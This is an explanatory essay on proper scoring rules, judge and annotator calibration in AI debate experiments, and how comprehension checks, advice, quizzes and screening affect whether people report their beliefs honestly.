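The length penalty was meant to stop judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story. Michael and colleagues set it at 0.05 points per round so that a judge who is 90 percent sure should still continue for another round if it would bring her to 92 percent, which would raise her score by about 0.07 points on average. An undecided judge has less reason to continue, since moving from 50 to 60 percent would add only 0.03 points.

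Participants earned an hourly wage, and their pay did not depend on their scores. The researchers ranked them on leaderboards by average score and asked them to maximize that average. While deciding, each judge saw a bar graph of the scores she would get depending on which answer proved right.

A leaderboard can weaken the incentive to report honestly that a proper score creates, because a judge who wants to come first cares about beating the other judges. Suppose two judges are tied before their last debate and both are 80 percent sure of the same answer. If one reports 80 percent and the other 99, the second finishes ahead four times out of five. The temptation to exaggerate is smaller when many debates remain, and it is unclear whether any judge acted on it.

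The averages show that judges lost points by misjudging their own accuracy. The third column below removes the length penalty, using the average number of rounds. The last column gives the average score, also without the penalty, that judges would have earned if they had picked the same answers but always stated a confidence equal to the average accuracy in that setting (84 percent for human debates).

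| Setting | Average score | Without the length penalty | With one fixed, accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Consultancy, human expert | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| Debate, AI experts | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| Consultancy, AI expert | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

Judges couldn't have known these accuracy rates in advance, but by varying their confidence from case to case, they should have scored higher than by reporting a single fixed number every time. They scored lower in all four settings. In three of them, they would have scored higher by saying 50 percent and leaving immediately, although they picked the right answer at least 74 percent of the time.

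A few confident mistakes may account for much of this, since a judge who assigns 99 percent to the wrong answer scores −6.6. In every setting, judges were overconfident when they stated confidence of 90 percent or more. In human debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time, and those who were less than 90 percent sure tended to be underconfident.

Judges also stopped debates too soon. In a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges wanted to avoid the time and effort of another round, which the scoring formula did not include. A judge who understood the score perfectly could still stop early to avoid that effort.

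It is harder to say whether misunderstanding the score caused the overconfidence. The judges were an unusual group, since 6 of the 19 participants belonged to the research team and 12 were experienced student debaters. They learned the right answer after every debate and discussed mistakes in regular meetings. If people like these were still overconfident, many were probably just too sure of their conclusions.

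### The judges who thought certainty paid

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges with less connection to the research, using Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. They looked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. Every judge earned $35 an hour, whatever their score.

In the first week, each judge answered 24 training questions, which were deliberately easier than those in the experiment. The questions were divided equally among two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy. In one kind of debate and one kind of consultancy, judges could question the AI experts, and in the other two they read a finished transcript. After each question, judges saw the right answer and an overall score based on a quadratic rule.

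The researchers chose that rule because it is proper and should therefore encourage calibrated confidence. But judges found the score confusing, and many believed they could maximize it by answering every question as confidently as possible. This is the opposite of the pull to center in the Pittsburgh experiment.

In the second week, judges answered 24 harder questions without seeing the right answers. Khan and colleagues then cut the group to 21, removing those who agreed least with the others and those who wrote poor explanations. They avoided selecting on accuracy because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was much the same.

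After this selection, the researchers removed the score and told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence. Each judge also spent one or two paid hours on a calibration game made by Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the main test, the 21 judges made 953 judgments without feedback. They were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and underconfident in debates.

It is unclear whether removing the score ended the overconfidence, because Khan and colleagues changed the instructions and added the calibration game at the same time. By then the questions were also harder and nine judges had left, and no comparison group kept the score. The platform also capped confidence at 95 percent, so judges who were rightly certain had to understate their confidence, which could explain part of the underconfidence.

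Khan and colleagues also describe the misunderstanding only briefly. "Many" could mean eight judges or twenty-five, and they don't say how they learned what judges believed or whether those judges gave extreme answers. Since pay didn't depend on the score, some judges may have misunderstood it and ignored it.

Still, as with the sellers of the $2 card, a stated belief about the rule is more direct evidence that someone misread it than an extreme report would be.

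The training may have encouraged that belief. When a judge is right, a more confident answer always earns a better quadratic score, and on easy questions she is usually right. In the Pittsburgh version that showed only feedback, reports also seemed to drift toward the extremes. If a judge got 90 percent of the training questions right, always saying 95 would have been close to the best strategy. She could have discovered the problem only once the questions became harder, but by then she no longer saw the answers.

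Researchers could easily test whether misreading the score makes judges' reports more extreme. They could give all new judges the same instructions and calibration practice, show the score to a random half, and ask everyone which report would earn the most for a judge who is 80 percent confident. If the judges who saw the score gave more extreme reports, mainly when they answered that question wrongly, misreading would be the likely cause.

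### What false certainty costs the judge

Suppose a judge is 80 percent sure of her answer, and such answers are right 80 percent of the time. If the quadratic rule penalizes her by the squared error described earlier, her average penalty is 0.16 when she reports 80 percent and 0.20 when she reports 100 percent. The next table compares this with a logarithmic score that uses natural logarithms. Dividing the logarithmic scores by 0.69 converts them to the larger numbers in Michael and colleagues' version.

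| Her report | Average quadratic penalty (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.170 | −0.54 |
| 95% | 0.183 | −0.64 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.200 | Unlimited loss |

The quadratic rule only slightly penalizes a judge who wrongly thinks that reporting full confidence is the best strategy. If she reports 100% when her true confidence is 80%, her penalty is 0.04 higher on average than if she had reported honestly, and still lower than if she had said 50%. With reports capped at 95%, the increase is about 0.02. She also scores better than an honest judge four times out of five, so she could easily keep believing that her strategy works.

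Under the logarithmic rule, saying 99 is worse on average than admitting complete ignorance. If she says 100, she scores zero when she is right and minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, when she is wrong. One such wrong answer would keep her average at minus infinity however well she did afterwards.

This makes the logarithmic rule better at punishing false certainty, but not necessarily easier to understand. A judge who reports 99 percent confidence when she is 80 percent sure gets a near-perfect score most of the time and occasionally a very low one, which she may blame on a tricky question. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale even though the bar graph showed them both possible scores before they decided. A cap such as Khan and colleagues' limits the penalty under either rule, but it also hides the difference between 95 and 99.

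### What it does to the debaters

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by log₂ of the final probability that the judge assigned to that debater's answer. They envisioned later training AI debaters in a similar way, with an AI judge trained on human judgments. In such a system, a human judge who misunderstands how she is scored also distorts the debaters' rewards.

If a judge says 80 percent, the winning debater scores 2 points more than the losing one. If she says 99 percent, the gap is 6.6 points. A developer could correct for exaggeration if every judge inflated every gap by the same factor. But a judge who always says 99 percent gives a narrow win the same reward as a decisive one.

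In an invented example, the evidence is thin in half of the debates, and a calibrated judge is 60 percent confident in the answer she favors. In the other half, the evidence is strong and she is 95 percent confident.

| | Calibrated judge | Judge who always says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's margin when evidence is thin | 0.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Winner's margin when evidence is strong | 4.2 points | 6.6 points |
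| Share of all winning margins that goes to wrong answers | 9% | 22.5% |

Both judges pick the same winners, so they are equally accurate. The calibrated judge makes most of her mistakes when her confidence is low, so those mistakes earn little reward. The judge who always says 99 makes just as many mistakes but rewards each one as much as a deserved win. A system trained on her reports would have more reason to learn to win weak cases with false arguments. It would also gain nothing from finding better evidence once she favored its side, because she would still say 99.

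The developer's other uses for confidence also fail. If judges report 99 percent confidence in every judgment, a filter that rejects anything below 75 percent rejects nothing, and weighting judges by confidence is the same as counting votes.

None of this happened to Khan and colleagues' debaters, because no one trained them on the judges' numbers. Instead, an AI model picked the most persuasive of several drafts. A developer can also reward debaters only for winning, so a misread confidence score does no harm unless it changes the verdict. But this treats every win alike, as does the judge who always says 99.

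### Newer studies without a score

Judges in the largest recent study had no confidence score to misread, so the study did not reproduce the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the decisions of 507 people recruited on Prolific. Most of them read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about technologies such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across the five experiments. Some participants received bonuses, but the researchers describe no payment for accurate or calibrated answers. An attention check tested whether participants had followed the topic of the discussion.

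Participants rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). These ratings aren't probabilities. Someone guessing between two answers has a 50 percent chance of being right, but could reasonably rate her confidence at 0. Participants who rate their confidence at 80 and are right 70 percent of the time are therefore not clearly overconfident.

Judges evidently still gave somewhat useful confidence ratings without any reward for doing so. In the pooled data from judges who had read a debate, 61.3 percent of judgments were right, compared with 74 percent of those with a rating of at least 75. Raising the cutoff to 85 brought accuracy to 75 percent but left only 27.6 percent of the judgments. Weighting votes by confidence helped less. In groups of three, it produced the right answer 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a simple majority,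 a difference of two groups out of 72.

Confidence and accuracy did not always move together:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

After hearing from a single expert, people were much more confident but no more accurate. Nobody had offered them points for certainty, so a one-sided argument can make people overconfident by itself. A developer who finds that judges are overconfident therefore can't assume that they misunderstood their incentives. If they are overconfident because they heard only one side, rewriting the explanation of the score would not help.

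*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues (2025), also studied how debate affects people who start with right or wrong beliefs, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges gained less accuracy in that study than in theirs, though the judges in the Carro study were less accurate to begin with. People may hold firmer views on such familiar topics, which would make calibration harder to assess, because a confident report could reflect a judge's prior beliefs as well as what she learned from the debate.

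## Which explanations and comprehension checks work

A developer who suspects that judges or annotators misunderstand their incentives can test them, but people can pass many comprehension checks without knowing which report pays best. In experiments on matching procedures, people who understood that honesty was in their interest were usually more honest, but those who could calculate results correctly were not reliably so. A short quiz before the task has some of the clearest evidence of any remedy for misunderstood scoring rules.

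### Five kinds of check

Ordinary comprehension questions test what people know about a rule, while Danz and colleagues test how people behave, either when they report under the rule (an indirect test) or when they respond to the payoffs alone (a direct test). The table gives an example of each kind of check for the annotator from earlier, who reports how likely answer A is to be better and who can win a prize under the binarized quadratic rule.

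| What the check tests | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the instructions | Does your chance of the prize depend on what other annotators report? | No |
| Computing a payoff | You report 70% for A, and the expert decides that B is better. What is your chance of the prize? | 51% |
| Seeing that truth pays | You are 80% sure that A is better. Could you raise your overall chance of the prize by reporting 70%? | No |
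| Reporting a known probability (indirect test) | A computer picked A or B at random, with an 80% chance of A. How likely is it that it picked A? | 80% |
| Choosing among the bare payoffs (direct test) | There is an 80% chance that your red ticket counts, and otherwise your blue one does. Which chances of winning do you want: 100% on red and 0% on blue, 96% and 36%, or 75% and 75%? | 96% and 36% |

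An annotator who passes the recall question has read the instructions but may still be unable to use them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people on Prolific ten yes-or-no questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. Everyone had first passed a three-question test on the procedure, but 43 of the 588 people who finished gave at least half of their answers a confidence below 50 percent. That makes little sense on a yes-or-no question, because someone who thinks her answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one.

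Computing payoffs is harder than recalling instructions, but it doesn't seem to predict honesty any better. Guillen and Hing (2013), in *Lying through Their Teeth*, paid students in Sydney to work out by hand how a matching procedure would assign six students to three schools. Most found the right answer, but those who did were no more likely to rank schools honestly afterwards. In the deferred acceptance experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, most people who learned to calculate the results still didn't see that honesty was best. In the Pittsburgh experiment, participants with full information could have answered the sample question about payoffs by moving the slider and letting the screen do the calculation, yet more than half of their reports were false when the stated chance was not 50 percent.

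Questions about whether honesty is the best strategy have the best record, at least in matching. People who scored above a threshold on Gonczarowski and colleagues' test mostly ranked honestly, and scores on the practical questions predicted honesty much better than scores on the abstract ones. But an annotator can answer the sample question by repeating what the employer told her. The employer could add a question about a different rule, such as the earlier plan that gives her a chance of the prize equal to the probability she gave to the better answer. Under that rule, someone who is 80 percent sure should say 100, but an annotator who has only memorized that honesty is best will say 80.

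Asking people to report a known probability is the check closest to the behavior the employer wants. Performance on it also seems related to how accurately people report on uncertain matters. Danz and colleagues looked at harder questions, which people answered after seeing a ball from the urn and where the correct answer was moderately far from 50. People with full information missed by more than 15 points 41 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people without numbers. The full-information group also misreported known probabilities more often. But a correct report doesn't show that someone understood the rule. About 90 percent of people at Ohio State correctly reported a known 60 percent chance under a rule that paid them to exaggerate.

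Asking annotators to choose among the payoffs alone, with no belief to report, tests whether they are tempted by an even pair of chances. Most people tested at Pittsburgh chose the wrong pair, but they were tested at the end of an unrelated study, so the results can't show whether people who choose the right pair also report more honestly. An employer could find out by giving the same annotators both this test and a belief-reporting task.

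### Why self-assessment is weak

Simply asking people whether they understood is cheaper than any of these checks. Danz and colleagues did so at the end of their experiment, with these results in percent:

| | Full information | Calculator | Rule in words | No numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said they understood how their pay would be calculated | 80 | 86 | 77 | 72 |
| Said they understood how their report affected their pay | 83 | 86 | 83 | 70 |
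| Said they always reported their most accurate guess | 70 | 81 | 75 | 85 |
| False reports when the stated chance was not 50% | 52.8 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 20.3 |

Among people with full information, 80 percent said they understood their pay, compared with 72 percent of people who saw no numbers, but those with full information misreported more than twice as often. With about 60 people in each group, the 8-point gap is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. Still, if self-assessment were a good check, the group that misreported most should have rated its understanding much lower.

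These people may have been right about what they knew. They had seen exactly how each report changed their two chances of winning, and the survey asked about that, not about which report gave the best overall chance. An annotator can also know a lot about how her pay works and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Asking people whether they had been accurate worked a little better, because the group with full information was less likely to say they had been. Still, 70 percent of that group said they had always reported their most accurate guess, although 85 percent had misreported a stated probability at least once. At least 55 percent must therefore have made this claim despite misreporting. Some may have sincerely believed that another number was more accurate than the one on the screen.

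### Removing people who fail

Researchers often use comprehension checks to decide whose answers to keep. This can improve the data without teaching anyone. Suppose 60 percent of annotators pass a check and report honestly 90 percent of the time, while the rest report honestly 40 percent of the time. Overall, 70 percent of reports are honest. If the researchers keep only the reports from annotators who passed, that share rises to 90 percent, although no one's behavior has changed.

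Sun and colleagues used such a screen when they paid people for reporting their confidence, using a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. People who failed the three-question test received 50 cents and had to leave, while the others could earn $2 plus a bonus of up to $3. The paper doesn't report how many people failed.

Sun and colleagues then applied a second filter, keeping only people who reported at least 50 percent confidence on more than half of the questions. A similar filter in their follow-up experiment reduced the sample from 1,364 people to 1,161. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment, and they concluded that the confidence filter in the first experiment had not introduced selection bias. But that filter removed people for reporting low confidence, so it also raised average confidence. The table averages their results over the ten questions, using only the answers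 people gave before seeing any AI advice.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone who finished | 66.7% | 65.4% | 1.3 points |
| First experiment, after the filter | 68.3% | 65.5% | 2.8 points |
| Follow-up, everyone who finished | 64.0% | 62.6% | 1.4 points |
| Follow-up, after the filter | 67.8% | 63.4% | 4.4 points |

The filter doubled measured overconfidence in the first experiment and tripled it in the follow-up. It was still defensible, because a person who used zero to mean "I'm guessing" had misread the scale, and keeping her answers would make people look less confident than they were. The main comparison holds with or without the filter, because every language model was overconfident by at least 15 points on the same questions. But the estimate of how overconfident people are depends on whom the researcher removes.

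Removing people who fail a comprehension check may also skew the feedback an employer collects. People who pass a test about probabilities are probably better with numbers than people who fail, and they may differ in what they think makes a good answer. Employers have reason to check for this, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators can reverse majority verdicts.

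Removing annotators who fail the quiz can also make a bad explanation look good. If only the most numerate tenth of annotators pass after a confusing explanation, while 80 percent pass after a clearer one, the first group may well report more accurately because they were better at the task to begin with. A fair comparison must include everyone who received each explanation, whether or not they passed.

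### A quiz helped more than extra words

*Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism* (Burfurd and Wilkening, 2018) compared three explanations of the procedure that Sun and colleagues later used. Its 125 participants in Melbourne saw a ball from one of two buckets and reported the chance that it came from bucket A. The correct answer was 67 percent after a dark ball and 33 percent after a light one. Each person did this fifteen times, and one randomly chosen round could pay $15.

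One group read a detailed description of the procedure, which used two lotteries. Another read a shorter version that compared the second lottery to drawing a chip from a bag. A third group chose between pairs of options on a list. Everyone took a quiz before starting.

| Explanation | Length of instructions | Average time for the whole experiment | Reports of 0 or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | 936 words | 1,089 seconds | 5.7% |
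| Chips in a bag | 397 words | 850 seconds | 4.8% |
| List of choices | 391 words | 1,212 seconds | 1.7% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, so more than doubling the length of the instructions brought no clear benefit. The list led to fewer extreme answers but seems to have caused a different mistake. After a dark ball, 17 percent of the answers on the list were 33, the correct answer for a light ball, so some people may have filled in the list backwards.

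In a second experiment, Burfurd and Wilkening kept the chips-in-a-bag version and dropped the quiz for one group. Without the quiz, reports were significantly less accurate, and many more people answered 0 or 100 percent. It made no difference whether people read the instructions and took the quiz on paper or on a screen.

Comparing groups that did and didn't take a quiz gives better evidence for quizzes than comparing people who pass with people who fail. It doesn't show why the quiz helped. Answering questions may have taught people how the procedure works, or just made them reread the instructions. It also doesn't show that a quiz would stop people from making the tempting trade in the binarized quadratic rule, since Burfurd and Wilkening used a different rule.

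### Advice, good and bad

An employer could tell annotators that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining why. Guillen and Hing tested such advice with 109 students. Each student competed against three computer players for places at four schools, worth $20, $15, $10 and $5 to the student. A procedure called top trading cycles assigned the places by letting students, in effect, trade their priority at local schools. The procedure is strategyproof, so students could not gain by ranking the schools dishonestly.

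The student had priority at the $15 school, and two of the computer players had priority at the $20 school. The good advice was that the procedure was designed so that truthful rankings gave her the best chance at the schools she favored. The bad advice was to be realistic about popular schools and to put her local school first if it was quite good.

| Advice | Students | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
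| None | 26 | 73% |
| Good | 28 | 50% |
| Bad | 29 | 28% |
| Both | 26 | 42% |

Bad advice lowered the share of honest rankings by 45 percentage points. Even good advice seemed to lower it by 23 points, but the standard error was 13, so that difference could be due to chance. The students also had little reason to trust what they read. Guillen and Hing presented the advice as something that might appear in a newspaper or spread by word of mouth, and told students it was not an instruction. Five students said they hadn't read the advice.

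Many honest students didn't seem to know why honesty was best. Seventeen put the $20 school first but ended up at one of the two worst schools, and 13 of them said they would reconsider their choice if they could play again. Nearly half of the honest students who answered another question said they would have changed their ranking if they had known the computer players' preferences, although that knowledge can't help under a strategyproof procedure. The published version of the study concludes that most participants were confused. Some may also have put the best school first as a gamble.

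Bad advice of this kind also circulates outside the laboratory. Boston switched to deferred acceptance in the mid-2000s, but Guillen and Hing quote a Boston parent who wrote on a blog in 2010 that she had to be "practical" and would rank a school she loved fourth. They found no replies on such blogs telling parents that ranking schools this way couldn't help. Many annotators trade tips in online forums, so they face a similar risk.

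Advice works better when it comes from the organization that runs the procedure. *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms* (2018) describes a field experiment in which first-year economics students were assigned one of three essay topics. Most wanted the same topic, but the procedure, called top trading cycles, divided them equally among the three. Some students read how the procedure worked, some read only that it was best to report their true preferences, and some read both. The advice made students more honest, while the description of the procedure made them less honest.

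Still, people who can see the payoffs may not follow advice, even when it is true and comes from a source they trust. At Pittsburgh, the introductory slides ended with advice to be accurate, but many people who could see the payoffs did not follow it.

An annotator who follows advice may be obeying it without understanding the incentive scheme. If the advice is true and she trusts the employer, her reports are as useful as those of someone who understands. But Guillen and Hing's results suggest that the next piece of advice could easily change her mind, and she would also keep reporting honestly if the employer switched to a rule that punished honesty. *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets* (Guillen and Veszteg, 2019) uses reversed procedures to expose this difference, because an obedient person keeps listing schools from best to worst.

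### Turning a score into simple choices

Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, offers a script meant to make the reason for honesty obvious. To find out what a cheeseburger is worth to a participant, the experimenter describes 2,000 questions. In each, the participant chooses between the cheeseburger and a sum of money, from one cent to $20. One question, chosen at random, determines what she receives. To save time, she names only the amount at which she would switch to the money.

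Healy uses an example with six questions and a die to explain why lying can never help a participant and can hurt her. The die roll decides which question counts. If she lies on the third question, the lie changes nothing unless the die shows three, in which case she gets the option she likes less. The same argument works for the price list of probabilities that Healy and Kagel used.

The employer can't rewrite the binarized quadratic rule as a list with two options in each row. Healy shows in his slides that only rules with a particular payoff curve can take that form, and this rule has a different curve. Switching to such a list therefore changes the payoffs as well as the explanation.

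Experiments have had mixed results on how much lists help. Healy cites Holt and Smith (2016), who found that people came closest to the correct probability with a list. The same procedure without a list was less accurate, and the binarized quadratic rule was the least accurate. Burfurd and Wilkening gave people a similar task and found that a list did not improve accuracy. Healy also reports a 2018 experiment with Brown in which people did not answer truthfully when all the rows were on one screen, but did when each row had its own screen and the rows came in random order. Brown and Healy think that people treated the full list as one large choice.

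Healy still recommends the single list, because asking every row separately is rarely practical. An annotator who compares thousands of answers couldn't go through 100 screens for each pair. She could do it once or twice during training, though nobody seems to have tested whether she would remember the lesson.

Katuščák and Kittsteiner, in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, propose a similar approach for any strategyproof procedure and test it on top trading cycles. Their description resembles the menu description that improved understanding much more than behavior in the deferred acceptance experiment. Healy's list follows the same logic, since a random draw decides which two options are available and the annotator's report only decides which of them she gets.

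A better format can also hide mistakes instead of correcting them. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) compared two versions of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for probabilities, one in which people stated a number and one that used a clock. With enough naive participants, the clock version gave more accurate results, partly because more people chose the best strategy and partly because it censored some naive answers, leaving them unrecorded. This censoring improves the average without teaching those people anything, as does removing people who fail a quiz.

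### What practice teaches

Practice helps only if the feedback shows people why honesty pays. At Pittsburgh, feedback about their chance of winning the prize made people less honest over ten periods, and people who had full information from the start did not improve. Among those who read the rule in words and got no feedback, false reports seemed to fall over time, although the trend was marginally significant (p = 0.077). Danz and colleagues suggest that people were thinking less about the incentives by then.

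Showing simulated results might not help either. Suppose an employer simulates 1,000 rounds for an annotator whose belief is 80 percent, once with honest reports and once with reports of 70 percent. The honest reports should win about 840 times and the dishonest ones about 830. But in roughly a quarter of such demonstrations, the dishonest reports would come out ahead by luck, and the annotator would wrongly learn that they are better. Showing the exact overall chances of winning avoids this problem.

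The calculator at Pittsburgh displayed those chances. It only partly corrected reports of known probabilities, but it helped more with the harder guesses that people made after seeing a ball. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50, people with the calculator were off by more than 15 points in 31 percent of cases, about as often as people who saw no numbers. It is unclear from the calibration game that debate judges played whether practice helps, because the researchers had also removed the confusing score.

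### A testing sequence for a feedback project

A project that plans to pay for stated probabilities could try out its explanation before it collects any labels that matter:

1. **Compare explanations at random.** Tell everyone, truthfully, that honest reports give the best chance of the prize. Give a random half the full explanation that the project plans to use. The comparison at Pittsburgh supports this step.
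2. **Give everyone a quiz.** Correct any mistakes, record the first answers, and keep people who fail in the comparison. Burfurd and Wilkening's experiment supports the quiz. That corrections would help further is an inference.
3. **Ask which report pays best.** Include one question about a rule that rewards exaggeration. Evidence from matching supports practical questions, but their use with scoring rules is an inference, and so is the trick question.
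4. **Ask for known probabilities.** Use chances such as 20 and 80 percent, because misreporting at Pittsburgh was worst there, and keep the payoffs off the screen where people decide. There is good evidence for the choice of probabilities and weaker evidence for the choice of screen.
5. **Offer the bare payoffs.** Evidence shows that this reveals whether the payoffs tempt people toward the middle. Whether it predicts which annotators will misreport is unknown.
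6. **Show some people a misleading tip.** It should resemble one that might circulate in a forum, and the project should correct it afterwards. Students clearly followed bad advice, but it is an inference that annotators would too.
7. **Repeat the known probabilities later.** Mix them in with ordinary work after a few weeks. This step is an inference from the Pittsburgh group that became less honest as it gained experience.

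Projects that pay for one randomly chosen label should also check that annotators take every label seriously. *Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) proposes testing this in experiments by observing each person both when they make several choices, one of which will count, and when they make only one. Applying this method to annotation would again be an inference.

The comparison in the first step would need about 80 annotators in each group, each making one report, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in false reports from 40 to 20 percent. Detecting a drop from 30 to 20 percent would take about 290 in each group.

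If the full explanation makes reports less honest, the project could ask for less precision. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a probability is above some cutoff, which allows stronger incentives. For example, the project could offer the annotator a single row of Healy's list, a choice between winning the prize if A is better and winning it with a 70 percent chance. If she is 80 percent sure of A, choosing the 70 percent chance lowers her chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 70 instead of 80 lowers it by one point. The project would learn only whether she is more than 70 percent sure, and if she is 71 percent sure, she still has little reason to choose carefully.
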